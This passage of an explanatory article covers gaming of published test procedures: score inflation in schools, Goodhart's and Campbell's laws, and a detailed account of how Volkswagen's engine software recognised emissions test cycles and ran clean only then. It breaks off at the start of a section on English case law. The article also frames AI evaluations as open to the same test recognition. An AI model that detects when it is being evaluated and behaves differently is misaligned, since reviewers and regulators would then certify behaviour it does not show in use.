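# Gaming of known test procedures: emissions defeat devices, fuel-economy cycles, school tests and AI evaluations

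## Why regulators fix tests in advance, and what can go wrong

Gaming a known test procedure means using advance knowledge of a test to get a better result without a matching improvement in what the test is meant to measure. A test procedure is the written description of a test's tasks, settings and scoring. Regulators usually set and publish these before anyone takes the test. Carmakers know the speeds at which a laboratory will run their cars, schools know the format of the state examination, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) may know which evaluations a reviewer will run on their next model. In the most notorious case, Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that recognised the official emissions test and switched off part of the pollution controls the rest of the time. Most gaming is much less blatant, and much of it is legal.

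### What a fixed test is for

In an emissions test, a laboratory runs the car on rollers, so that its wheels turn while it stays in place. The car follows a test cycle, which is a prescribed sequence of speeds over time. The American FTP-75 cycle lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 mph. The protocol also specifies the laboratory's temperature. *How They Did It*, a study of the Volkswagen software by Contag, Li and colleagues, gives the reasons for specifying the test so closely. A fixed protocol makes measurements repeatable and comparable, and public conditions let an independent party run the test transparently and fairly. Without a fixed protocol, a difference between two cars' results could come from the temperature or from how hard the driver accelerated.

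Schools also need to treat examinees equally. In *Measuring Up*, an essay on what school tests can and cannot show, Koretz (2008) points out that "standardized test" means only that all examinees face the same tasks, administered and scored in the same way. The aim is to keep irrelevant differences out of the comparison, though people often use the term disparagingly for multiple-choice or commercial exams.

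A regulator that can fine a company or keep its product off the market needs a rule that the company could have known beforehand. A court can also check whether a car exceeded a written limit on a set test cycle far more easily than it can check an official's judgement that the car seemed dirty. A surprise standard would punish engineers and teachers for choices they could no longer change, because engineers settle much of an engine's design well before the car goes on sale and teachers plan a course months ahead of the exam. The economist Edward Lazear has worked out conditions under which announcing a test produces more effort than keeping it secret. Reviewers of an AI model who want to complete a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) before its release must also settle the tests early, while the developer can still change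 the model.

### A test is a sample

A test almost always examines only a sample of its domain, which is everything people want to learn from the result. If it covered the whole domain, publishing it in advance would do little harm.

Koretz explains this with the example of a magazine publisher who wants to hire interns with strong vocabularies. Words that everyone knows (bath, carpet) or nobody knows (siliculose, vilipend) wouldn't help the publisher distinguish between applicants, so the test uses 40 words of middling difficulty, such as feckless and minuscule. A typical high-school student knows about 11,000 root words, according to the version of the example in Education Week (2008). Each word on the test therefore stands for about 275 that the student knows. If feckless were replaced with parsimonious, and the two were equally hard, some applicants would gain or lose a point, but the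 average over many applicants would stay the same.

Now suppose that somebody gets hold of the list and gives every applicant a short lesson on the 40 words just before the test. An applicant who already knew 20 of them raises her score from 50 to 100 per cent, but her vocabulary of 11,000 words grows by only 20, which is less than a fifth of one per cent. The publisher will then hire the applicants who paid attention to the lesson, whatever the size of their vocabulary.

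Koretz calls this score inflation, a rise in scores larger than the rise in what the test is meant to measure. The test and its 40 words had no flaw, but the inference from the score to the vocabulary was no longer sound. For Koretz, validity belongs to such inferences, never to the test itself. He also notes an exception for a teacher who wants to know whether the class has learnt this week's word list. The list is then the whole domain, not a sample from it, and students are meant to drill it.

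In Education Week (2008), Koretz compared a test to a political poll. A test can leave out most of the subject without much problem when little depends on the result, just as a pollster can learn a lot about a country from a thousand people. The omission becomes a problem if a campaign finds out which thousand people will be polled, because it can then focus on winning them over.

Not everyone accepts that high stakes make schools behave this way. *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies* (Phelps, 2017) calls it a popular but fallacious belief that high-stakes testing induces teaching to the test and so produces artificial gains. Only measurements can settle what happens in real schools and why, but the arithmetic of the 40 words holds either way.

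### Five responses to a known test

Koretz sorts test preparation in schools into seven types. Five types of response are enough to compare cars, schools and software, and one of them hardly exists in schools.

| Response | In a school | In a car | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Teachers find better methods, or teach more | Engineers build an engine that runs cleaner everywhere | Legitimate; the reason for having the test |
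| Shifting effort toward tested material | Lessons drop topics that rarely come up in the exam | Engineers work on the speeds in the test cycle and neglect others | Disputed |
| Tuning to the test | Pupils learn tricks that work only on multiple-choice questions | The maker prepares the car in ways that help only on the rollers | Disputed; often legal |
| Test recognition | Hardly possible | Software infers that a test is under way and changes the engine's behaviour | Illegitimate when it hides ordinary behaviour |
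| Falsifying the result | Staff correct the answer sheets afterwards | The maker reports figures that nobody measured | Illegitimate |

Shifting effort toward tested material is disputed because it is often what the regulator wanted. If a test shows that ninth-graders cannot solve basic algebraic equations, their teachers ought to spend more time on equations. But scores inflate when teachers take that time from other material that also matters. Policymakers have hoped to prevent this by matching tests closely to the official curriculum. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that this fails because even when everything on the test is worth teaching, teachers can neglect important material that the test leaves out.

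Tuning to the test means making changes that improve results under test conditions but do little or nothing outside them. Koretz calls the school version coaching. A little coaching can make scores more accurate, as when young children practise filling in the bubbles on a machine-read answer sheet. More often it wastes time or inflates scores.

The line between shifting effort and tuning can be drawn fairly exactly. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, breaks a test into elements of performance and gives each one two weights. The test weight *w* is how strongly the element moves the score. The inference weight *v* is how much it matters to what people want to know. With *p* for performance on an element, the simplest, additive version is:

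score = Σ *w·p*  target = Σ *v·p*

On a short test, many elements with a substantial *v* have a *w* of zero because no question covers them. Other elements, such as the format of the questions, have a *v* of zero but still affect the score. Shifting effort raises *p* where *w* is high and lets it fall where *w* is low, even though *v* may be large there. Tuning works mainly through the elements whose *v* is zero.

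The two also affect scores differently. An applicant who has learnt the publisher's 40 words does know those words. Koretz's example of coaching is a pupil who memorises common whole-number triangles, such as 3:4:5, because exam questions on Pythagoras' theorem tend to use them. She will appear to have mastered the theorem, so her score is misleading even about the topic tested.

Test recognition means detecting from the circumstances that a test is under way and behaving differently as a result. A pupil always knows when an exam is on and can try harder during it, but cannot know more algebra just for those two hours, whereas an engine can run cleaner just for a half-hour test. A car tuned to the test does well whenever conditions resemble it, whether or not a test is under way, while a car with test recognition has a separate mode used only in the laboratory. The distinction is not always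 sharp, because software can also react to a condition that happens to hold in every laboratory, such as a certain air temperature.

*Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) describes private contractors in Texarkana who taught disadvantaged children and were paid according to the children's gains in test scores. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. They argued that they had met the agreed goal, which was to raise scores on that one test. Most people thought this scandalous, but Campbell wrote that people still disagreed about whether drilling the children on similar questions from other tests would have been acceptable.

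The boundaries matter partly because a higher score looks the same whichever response produced it. Koretz proposes an "acid test" of whether gains carry over to other measures of the domain and to performance in the real world. This test separates real gains from empty ones, but it can't establish whether anyone cheated, since a teacher who narrowed her lessons in good faith and one who erased wrong answers will both fail it.

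Each kind of gaming also needs a different remedy. If schools or carmakers neglect whatever the test leaves out, the regulator can widen what the test covers or vary it from year to year. This does not work against software that can recognise the new test as easily as the old one, so the regulator needs to disguise the test or inspect the code. Neither step prevents false records, which require the regulator to control who handles the measurements. Penalties are also much easier to justify when a company has lied than when it has only read the rulebook closely.

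### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The idea is older than the two 1970s laws that writers on this subject nearly always cite. Koretz quotes E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardised achievement tests, who warned in 1951 that widespread and continued use of a test will "tend to reduce the correlation between the test series and the criterion series", the criterion being what the test stands in for. Lindquist wrote this when school tests had very few consequences.

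Around 1970, research by Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending, because a stable relationship would let it control the money supply with interest rates alone. It lifted them in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, a total that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the relationship predicted. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the relationship for a narrower measure of money held up, and that abroad too, in most developed countries, the relationship that broke down worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred indicator.

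*Problems of monetary management* (Goodhart, 1975), a paper for a conference in Sydney, introduced Goodhart's law as a joke. The law is that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...".

That claim is about relationships that hold until someone puts pressure on them, and it does not require cheating. By Goodhart's account, the British banks were competing openly for deposits by offering better interest rates, as the reform encouraged them to do. He had no theory behind the sentence. In his encyclopedia entry on the subject, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. He also remarks that authorities that have set a target want to show that they have met it, and may hold back from intervening when they notice that somebody is manipulating the figures.

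In *Audit in the British University system*, which is about the inspection of universities, the anthropologist Strathern (1997) later gave the popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is catchier than the earlier version but much more absolute, because it omits "tend to".

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy, and study how the correlation between goal and measure changes as someone pushes the measure higher. The result depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large gaps occur. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal. In the strong form it harms the goal, which is more likely when the discrepancy has a long tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and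 Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent, and find that this changes little as long as both have thin tails. This suggests that regulators should worry more about how large the gap between test and ordinary use can get than about its typical size.

Some disappointment is to be expected even without gaming. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of decision-making agents, describes one mechanism of Goodhart's law as purely statistical, because an unbiased estimate stops being unbiased once somebody selects the best result. The top scorer among a hundred honest candidates was probably a bit lucky, so a weaker result later doesn't prove gaming.

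A measure can sometimes withstand gaming. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, model people who manipulate the inputs to a prediction at a known cost. For some kinds of cost, they derive a prediction rule that manipulation does not make less accurate. They do this by judging each candidate rule on the data people would supply in response to it, which requires knowing the costs of manipulation.

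Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, presented a version of his paper at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, a year before Goodhart's joke. His law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is there to monitor. Goodhart's sentence doesn't mention this second effect, the damage to the process itself. Campbell's example is American police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes solved. Some officers failed to record complaints. Worse, the pressure to raise that share distorted justice as well as the statistic, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some he had not committed.

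Campbell offered his laws "at least for the U.S. scene" and called his evidence mostly anecdotal, although he found similar trouble in Soviet industry, where factories made the largest nails when targets were set by weight and the smallest when they were set by number. He still thought achievement tests may well be valuable under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lose their value when the scores become the goal. He wanted researchers to study why some indicators, such as the census, seemed relatively immune to corruption, and how corruption is discovered in others, as it was by an outside evaluator in Texarkana.

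## Volkswagen: engine software that recognised the emissions test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented case of test recognition, because computer scientists later obtained and analysed the engine software. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's overview *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States in model years 2009 to 2016. In ordinary driving the cars with the 2.0-litre engine emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and those with the 3.0-litre engine up to nine times.

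### What clean diesel exhaust costs

A petrol engine draws in fuel and air together and lights the mixture with a spark. A diesel engine compresses only air and then injects the fuel, which ignites before it has mixed evenly with the air and leaves soot. Diesel engines also produce more nitrogen oxides (NOx) than petrol engines, and the law limits both soot and NOx.

Engineers can lower NOx by feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine's intake. As Contag and colleagues explain, this works very well but produces more soot, which a filter must catch. The engine must burn the filter clean roughly every 500 km, which takes 10 to 15 minutes of very hot exhaust. A car that makes only short trips may never get hot enough, and its owner then has to take it for a fast drive or to a garage. More soot also wears the filter out sooner. New York's attorney general alleged in a complaint against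 Volkswagen that the company's filter would last only 50,000 miles under normal load, when it had to last 120,000.

Other controls remove NOx after combustion. A storage catalyst, also called a lean NOx trap, absorbs it for 30 to 300 seconds. The engine then has to run on a richer mixture for 2 to 10 seconds to clear the catalyst, which uses extra fuel and produces more soot. The alternative is to inject urea into the exhaust, where it breaks down the NOx in a different catalyst. This is more effective, but the car needs a dosing system and a tank that has to be kept full. In a 2006 talk, a Volkswagen engineer asked which of the two was right for passenger cars under the American limit. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*, a slide presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), reproduces the talk's title page.

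A carmaker that turns these controls down saves fuel, urea or filter wear. The driver notices the savings and doesn't notice the NOx.

### The FTP-75 cycle

The United States limited these cars to 0.07 grams of NOx per mile on the FTP-75, a half-hour test cycle that imitates a trip through city traffic. According to *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), the car starts cold, stops 23 times, never goes much above 56 mph and stands still for almost a fifth of the time. The laboratory is between 68 and 86 °F, and the air conditioning stays off.

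FTP-75 is a gentle cycle, and US regulators had already added others to cover conditions it leaves out, including US06, which has higher speeds and much harder acceleration, and SC03, which is run in a hot laboratory with the air conditioning on. But these cycles are also fixed and public, and Contag and colleagues found Volkswagen firmware (the software stored in a car's control units) with profiles that matched them too.

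### How the software told a test from a trip

All the affected cars had the same type of engine control unit, the EDC17, made by the German supplier Bosch. The unit reads sensors and controls fuel injection timing, exhaust recirculation and other engine functions. Bosch writes the software, and each carmaker supplies the calibration, the settings that determine how the software behaves in a given model. Contag and colleagues saw no sign that carmakers wrote any of the code, and they found strong evidence that Bosch had created the test-detection function and that Volkswagen had enabled it.

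The researchers worked from Bosch's function sheets, which document the software block by block and which car tuners trade online. They got the firmware from tuners and from Volkswagen's website for repair shops. Since Bosch had not supplied the function sheets, the researchers could not be completely sure that they were genuine, but the important parts matched the code.

The detection block appears in the function sheets as the "customer-specific acoustic condition", the customer being the carmaker. The name suggests a connection to engine noise. The block outputs a single variable, which is 1 when the car should behave as in a test and 0 when it should behave as on the road.

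When the driver starts the engine, the software checks the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. In the firmware the researchers describe, the temperatures can be anywhere from −50 to 140 °C, and the pressure need only reach 795 hectopascals, which is normal at about 2,000 metres above sea level, so almost any start passes. The software then sets the variable to 1, and the car drives off in its clean mode.

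From then on, several conditions can set the variable to 0. One is a timer that starts when the driver first presses the accelerator past a certain point, and another is a count of engine revolutions. A more elaborate condition, which appeared in May 2007, compares the distance driven with the time taken.

Because a test cycle prescribes the car's speed throughout, it also fixes how far the car has gone at every second. For each profile the software stores two curves, a lower and an upper limit on distance. The trip remains compatible with a profile as long as

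lower(*t*) ≤ *d* ≤ upper(*t*)

where *d* is the distance covered so far and *t* is the time since the car first exceeded a set speed. As soon as the trip breaks either limit, the software rules that profile out and does not reconsider it. Once it has ruled out every profile, it sets the variable to 0.

At the average speed of FTP-75, a car covers about 5.7 km in ten minutes. A car that has covered 12 km by then, or only 1 km in a traffic jam, is far outside a narrow band around that cycle. The faster car might still match a motorway cycle, in which case it keeps its emissions low until the trip departs from that cycle too.

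The number of profiles grew from five in the function sheets of 2007 to seven in early 2009 and ten in later firmware. The three newest were much looser, and one was wide enough to fit ten known test cycles. A band that wide also fits a lot of ordinary driving, so a car using it would often have kept its emissions low on the road. For these three profiles, the software therefore also checked the steering wheel, which doesn't need to be turned when a car is tested on rollers. If the wheel stayed more than 20 degrees from centre for about a second, the software ruled the profile out.

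Contag and colleagues had no function sheet for the steering check, so they reconstructed it from the code. They found it in only four versions of the firmware, all for the Passat and all apparently released in December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions. These versions matched more test cycles than any others in the study. One of those cycles was the WLTP, which the European Union only began to use for official approvals in 2017. That match may simply reflect how wide the bands were.

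When the variable is 0, other parts of the engine software read a second set of calibration values. The car then injects different amounts of fuel and can recirculate less exhaust. In the 2005 function sheets, the variable affected only fuel injection and, in some versions, fuel supply pressure. By March 2009, one version listed ten affected subsystems, including the particulate filter. This is consistent with engineers first using the function to adjust injection, perhaps even for noise, and then finding more and more uses for it.

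### Why the error was one-sided

Software like this can make two kinds of error. It can run the engine cleanly on an ordinary trip, which uses a little more fuel and wears the filter slightly, or it can switch to the dirty calibration during an official test, which could lose the company its permission to sell the car. Volkswagen's software made many errors of the first kind to avoid the second. Nearly every trip began in the clean mode, and the car left that mode only when the driving no longer matched any stored test cycle.

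The software therefore never had to confirm that a test was under way, which would have been much harder. Contag and colleagues point out that a defeat device can be quite imprecise as long as its only errors are to mistake ordinary driving for a test. General Motors had used an even simpler signal in its early 1990s Cadillacs, whose engines ran differently when the air conditioning was on.

With some profiles, the software could rule out a test slightly before the end of a cycle. This carried a small risk, but switching modes that late would hardly have affected the result.

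### The firmware survey

To see how widespread the function was, Contag and colleagues wrote a program called CurveDiff. It searches firmware for places where the code looks up two curves for the same moment and compares both with the same distance. It extracts the curves, converts the published test cycles from speeds into distances, and checks whether any cycle fits between the two curves.

They ran it on 963 firmware images, each a complete copy of the software for a version of the control unit. It finished analysing 924 (the paper's introduction gives 926) and found a potential defeat device in 406, or 44 per cent. At least one profile was active in 333 of these. In the other 73, Volkswagen had disabled the comparison by filling in curves that no trip could satisfy.

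The word "potential" is needed because the program shows only that the firmware compares a trip with official test cycles. That comparison is hard to explain innocently, but it doesn't establish what the engine does with the result. For exhaust recirculation, the researchers also checked this automatically. The variable could affect recirculation in at least 268 firmware images, and in 247 of those it did change the settings.

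The 44 per cent also isn't an estimate for Volkswagen's cars as a whole, because the sample was limited to the images available from the repair website and the tuners. Some images with matching profiles date from as late as October 2016, a year after the scandal broke. According to the paper, other conditions may determine whether the device operates, so these images don't prove that Volkswagen continued cheating.

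The program needed less than two minutes per image on average, at least a hundred times faster than a test on rollers. But it looks only for a trick that the researchers already understood, so it would miss a plain timer such as the one they found by hand in a Fiat.

### A road study that was not looking for fraud

The testing that caught Volkswagen began as an attempt to show European legislators that low diesel emissions were feasible, according to Carder and colleagues. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had driven diesel cars on the road with portable instruments and found that they exceeded European NOx limits by an average factor of 4 to 7. The American limit was stricter, and European makers were selling diesels there that met it, so the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to test some of those cars.

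In November 2012 the ICCT asked for proposals. A team at West Virginia University proposed a programme costing about $194,000 and received about $69,000. It planned to work around Morgantown, where it was based, and in northern Florida, but went to southern California instead to find suitable cars. There it could use the laboratory of the state regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), to get baseline figures. The university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), later wrote in slides that "serendipity played a major role".

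The team rented two of the cars and borrowed the third from a private owner. It checked all three for fault codes and drove them on five set routes with a portable emissions analyser in the back. The routes were a motorway in Los Angeles, the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road with a climb of about 1,000 metres. The team also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, nearly 4,000 km. Thompson and colleagues called the cars Vehicles A, B and C in their report. The university later confirmed, in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), that the two with high emissions were Volkswagens.

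| Car | NOx control | On the five road routes | On rollers, FTP-75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Storage catalyst | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Urea | 5 to 20 times the limit | Little more than a third of the limit |
| BMW | Urea | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

The study's details rule out several innocent explanations. With the instruments and two people on board, the Volkswagens weighed about 10 per cent more than the official test assumes, far too little to multiply NOx by 15. The road tests began with warm engines, when emissions should be lower than after the cold start of FTP-75. The team had also compared its portable analyser with CARB's laboratory instruments on the same Passat. The driving was not always unusual either. The route through central Los Angeles was largely the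 one from which engineers had derived the FTP cycle, and even there the Jetta emitted at least 15 times the limit.

On the long trip the Passat averaged about six times the limit, but it stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady motorway speed. The BMW met the American standard in most road driving, showing that a diesel could do so, as the ICCT had hoped. But its emissions rose steeply in the mountains, so a high reading in one kind of driving proves little. Thompson and colleagues were careful to limit their conclusions to the three cars.

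They presented the data in March 2014 and delivered the report in May. CARB then pursued the matter with Volkswagen. The company spent about a year blaming technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, according to the EPA's later notice of violation. In December 2014 Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall, but CARB retested the cars and found only a limited improvement. The two agencies said they would not certify the 2016 models until the company could explain the figures. On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen's engineers admitted to CARB that the cars had a defeat device. The EPA issued its notice on 18 September, and the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned a few days later.

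Regulators could not explain the discrepancy that the road study found. They got the explanation from Volkswagen, over which they had considerable leverage because the company could not sell its next diesels without their approval.

### Why another laboratory test would have passed the cars

In the West Virginia study, CARB's laboratory used its own staff and instruments to run the Jetta through the FTP-75 test cycle twice and the Passat three times. Both cars passed easily, with little variation between runs. More repetitions would have made the laboratory figures more precise without showing what the cars emitted on the road.

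Repeating a test protects against bad instruments, careless staff and an unusual car, but not against software that recognises the test, because every correct repetition recreates the conditions that keep the software in its clean mode. An independent laboratory would have got the same result, especially if it followed the protocol closely. Testing more of the published cycles would not have helped much either, since the firmware could hold profiles for those too.

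A laboratory could still have detected the cheating by departing from the protocol, for example by running an unpublished sequence of speeds on the rollers, turning the steering wheel, or continuing the test long after the official cycle ended. But its staff would have needed a reason to try this, and a failure on an improvised test would not have breached the written limit. American rules at the time did not require passenger cars to pass any emissions test on the road.

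Kirill Levchenko, who led the San Diego part of the firmware research, concluded in UC San Diego's *Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests* (2017) that "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore," referring to the rollers that cars are driven on in laboratory tests. Road tests alone would not have been enough either. European researchers had been measuring excess NOx on the road for years, and engineers could plausibly attribute some of it to urea systems working poorly when the exhaust is cool in slow traffic. The Volkswagen result was hard to explain away because the same cars tested clean in the laboratory and dirty on the road.

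### What it cost, and who has answered for it

The EPA's first notice covered the 2.0-litre cars. A second, in November 2015, covered 3.0-litre cars of model years 2014 to 2016, and later that month Volkswagen told the agency that every 3.0-litre diesel it had sold in the United States since 2009 had a defeat device. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. According to Carder and colleagues, the EPA had already sued Volkswagen in 1974 over defeat devices in four models, and that case ended with a settlement of $120,000.

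Between January 2017 and July 2018 the EPA and CARB approved a series of modifications for different Volkswagen models, but they rejected one for Passats with manual gearboxes. The affair has cost about $30 billion, according to EHN's *Volkswagen executives convicted in emissions fraud as fallout from diesel scandal continues*, a summary of New York Times reporting.

Estimates of the damage to health come from models, because nobody can trace an individual death to a particular car. Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health*, multiplied the excess NOx per kilometre measured on the road by the distance the cars had probably driven. They spread the total over a map of the country and used an atmospheric model to work out how much extra fine dust and ozone people breathed. They then used published studies linking exposure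 to mortality to estimate that the excess emissions between 2008 and 2015 would cause 59 early deaths in the United States. The 95 per cent interval runs from 10 to 150, partly because so few cars had been measured on the road.

The damage in Europe was much larger, because Volkswagen sold most of the roughly 11 million affected cars outside the United States. *Public health impacts of excess NOx emissions from Volkswagen diesel passenger vehicles in Germany* (Chossière et al., 2017) used a similar method to estimate that the 2.6 million cars sold in Germany caused about 1,200 early deaths across Europe over the same years.

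Criminal courts have moved slowly. The first German verdict was against Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, who received a suspended sentence of one year and nine months and had to pay €1.1 million. That judgment is final, according to cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*. Volkswagen separately agreed to accept €4.1 million from him in compensation, but the damage attributed to him is around €300 million. By October 2026 a court had ruled that the shareholders' consent to this deal was invalid, according to *Dieselskandal*, a report on the German news site moz.de.

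In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud after a trial of almost four years (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*). The former head of diesel development received four and a half years in prison and the head of drive-train electronics two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences of 15 and 10 months (Euronews, 2025, *German court convicts four ex-Volkswagen managers of fraud in emissions scandal*). All four regard themselves as scapegoats and appealed.

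Winterkorn was due to stand trial with the four managers, but the court separated his case because of his health and has since halted it provisionally. He denies any criminal responsibility. When the four managers' trial ended, cases against 31 more defendants were still open. A second trial began in November 2025 and a third followed, each with five defendants. Prosecutors accuse the defendants in the third trial of helping to develop the software, or supporting its development, between 2006 and 2015 to increase the company's profits and thereby their own pay. In November 2026, more than eleven years after the EPA's notice, one of the fraud trials had to start again, and Rhein-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal* (2026) described the question of responsibility as still unresolved.

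## Where the law separates a defeat device from tuning for the test

Volkswagen's software was an easy legal case because it was designed to detect the test cycle. Most engine software isn't, but it constantly adjusts the emission controls to temperature, speed and load, and a manufacturer can choose adjustments that make the controls work best under test conditions. Legislators in the United States and Europe tried to separate acceptable adjustments from unacceptable ones by defining a "defeat device", but courts still disagree about what the definition covers.

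### The definitions and the duty to disclose

The American rules start from a wide category, the auxiliary emission control device. This is any design element that senses temperature, speed, gear or some other parameter in order to activate, adjust, delay or switch off part of the emission controls. For cars, section 86.1803-01 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations makes such a device a defeat device if it weakens the controls in conditions that may "reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal vehicle operation and use". The wording for heavy-duty engines, in eCFR's *§ 86.004-2 Definitions*, is almost the same. There are four exceptions for cars:

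- The official test already substantially includes the conditions in which the device operates.
- The vehicle needs the device as protection against damage or accident.
- The device does no more than is necessary to start the engine.
- The device is for emergency vehicles and meets a special need of theirs.

The first exception makes sense because a control that weakens during the test already costs the maker something in its official result.

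The European Union's Regulation 715/2007 combines the two American steps into one definition, which Cockerill (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, describes as worded "less than helpfully". Article 5(2) has three exceptions, similar to the first three American ones. The protection exception covers devices needed to protect the engine against damage or accident "and for safe operation of the vehicle". An opinion for the Court of Justice of the European Union shows that an older international regulation already had the same three exceptions.

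Neither definition mentions a test outside the exceptions. Both use the word "purpose", but read literally, the word refers to the purpose of activating or adjusting a control, and practically every temperature-dependent control in a modern engine has that purpose. The literal reading therefore covers much ordinary engineering, and makers and regulators have argued ever since about how much of it the legislators meant to include.

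American regulators depend less on the answer because makers must disclose their auxiliary devices. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires an application for certification to describe each device in detail and justify every one that makes the emissions controls less effective. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can reject a justification based on the technology available and refuse to certify the vehicle. ICCT (2016) points out that makers must report all their devices, not just those they consider suspicious. The EU introduced a comparable duty only in 2016.

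In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose at least eight auxiliary devices in about 104,000 diesel Jeeps and pick-up trucks. It could make that accusation without first proving that any of them was a defeat device. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), when the EPA investigates a car design, the manufacturer has to show that the design does not unnecessarily weaken emissions controls outside the official tests.

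### Cadillacs, trucks and a timer

Volkswagen compared each trip with stored test cycles, but several makers got a similar effect from a single signal.

Some Cadillacs of the early 1990s stalled when the climate control was running. General Motors solved this with a new chip that fed the engine a richer fuel mixture whenever the climate control was on. This raised carbon monoxide emissions to as much as 10 grams per mile, when the limit was 3.4. The official test didn't show the increase because laboratories ran it with the air conditioning off. In 1995 the company agreed to a settlement worth about $45 million, which included a recall of some 470,000 cars from model years 1991 to 1995.

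General Motors had an ordinary engineering reason for the chip, and the software did not check whether the car was being tested. But people often drive with the air conditioning on, so the device weakened the emissions controls in normal use, and none of the exceptions clearly applied. The company maintained that the dispute was over how to interpret the rules.

The heavy-duty engine case of 1998 was much larger. Seven makers, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, had sold about 1.3 million diesel engines whose software changed the timing of fuel injection during long stretches of steady motorway driving. This saved fuel and raised NOx to as much as three times the limit. The official test lasted about 20 minutes and had many stops and starts, so it included little steady cruising. The makers denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $83.4 million in civil penalties and spend far more on cleaner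 engines. The settlements also required the engines to stay within 1.25 times the limit over a broad zone of speeds and loads, whatever the driving pattern.

In the Fiat 500X, Contag and colleagues found software that cut back the cleaning of the NOx storage catalyst 1,600 seconds after the engine started. The European laboratory cycle of the time lasted 1,180 seconds. A timer can be set from the cycle's length alone, and it works the same on rollers or on a road. It also makes many more mistakes than Volkswagen's curves did, because it leaves the cleaning in place on every trip shorter than about 27 minutes, but these mistakes do the maker little harm.

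Temperature windows are the most common and most disputed type. The software fully recirculates exhaust gas only within a certain range of outside temperatures and reduces recirculation outside that range. Laboratories ran the European test at 20 to 30 °C, so a window could easily cover the whole test and exclude much of the year in northern Europe. Makers defend the windows on technical grounds. Cockerill accepted that recirculation carries known risks, such as soot and sticky deposits that can block a valve or make the engine misfire, though the parties disputed how severe these risks were.

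The ICCT tested two Mercedes models, the C180 and C200. According to its *VW defeat devices*, exhaust gas recirculation weakened at around 12 °C, and again depending on engine temperature. The urea system also became less effective with time, distance or the amount of urea used since the start. The effects seemed to add up, and together they raised NOx to as much as 20 times the limit. The measurements can't show why an engineer chose 12 °C, but this hardly mattered to the ICCT because the working definition in its *Catching defeat devices* (2019) doesn't depend on intent. It covers any change in calibration that raises emissions in normal use outside the test, unless cold starts, safety or the prevention of damage require it.

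### The EU Court of Justice reads the ban broadly

The Court of Justice first ruled on the European definition on 17 December 2020, in a French case about software that recognised the approval test. The court held that such software is a defeat device even if the better performance occasionally occurs on the road, according to Sidley's *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021). It also held that makers cannot justify a device by saying it keeps the engine from ageing or clogging. The exception for engine protection applies only if there is a sudden risk of damage that would endanger people while the car is moving.

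Three Austrian cases followed, decided on 14 July 2022. One of them, *GSMB Invest*, concerned a temperature window in the update that Volkswagen had installed to remove its original cheating software. Exhaust recirculation worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. The court held that this was a defeat device, because temperatures and altitudes outside those limits are also normal in the EU. It added that even a need to protect the engine cannot justify a device that would have to operate for most of the year under normal driving conditions. ICCT concluded that many calibrations in diesel cars, including cars sold before the rulings, should now count as prohibited.

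On this reading, regulators need to know when the emissions controls weaken and how often drivers encounter those conditions, but they don't have to find out what the maker wanted.

### The English High Court requires a purpose

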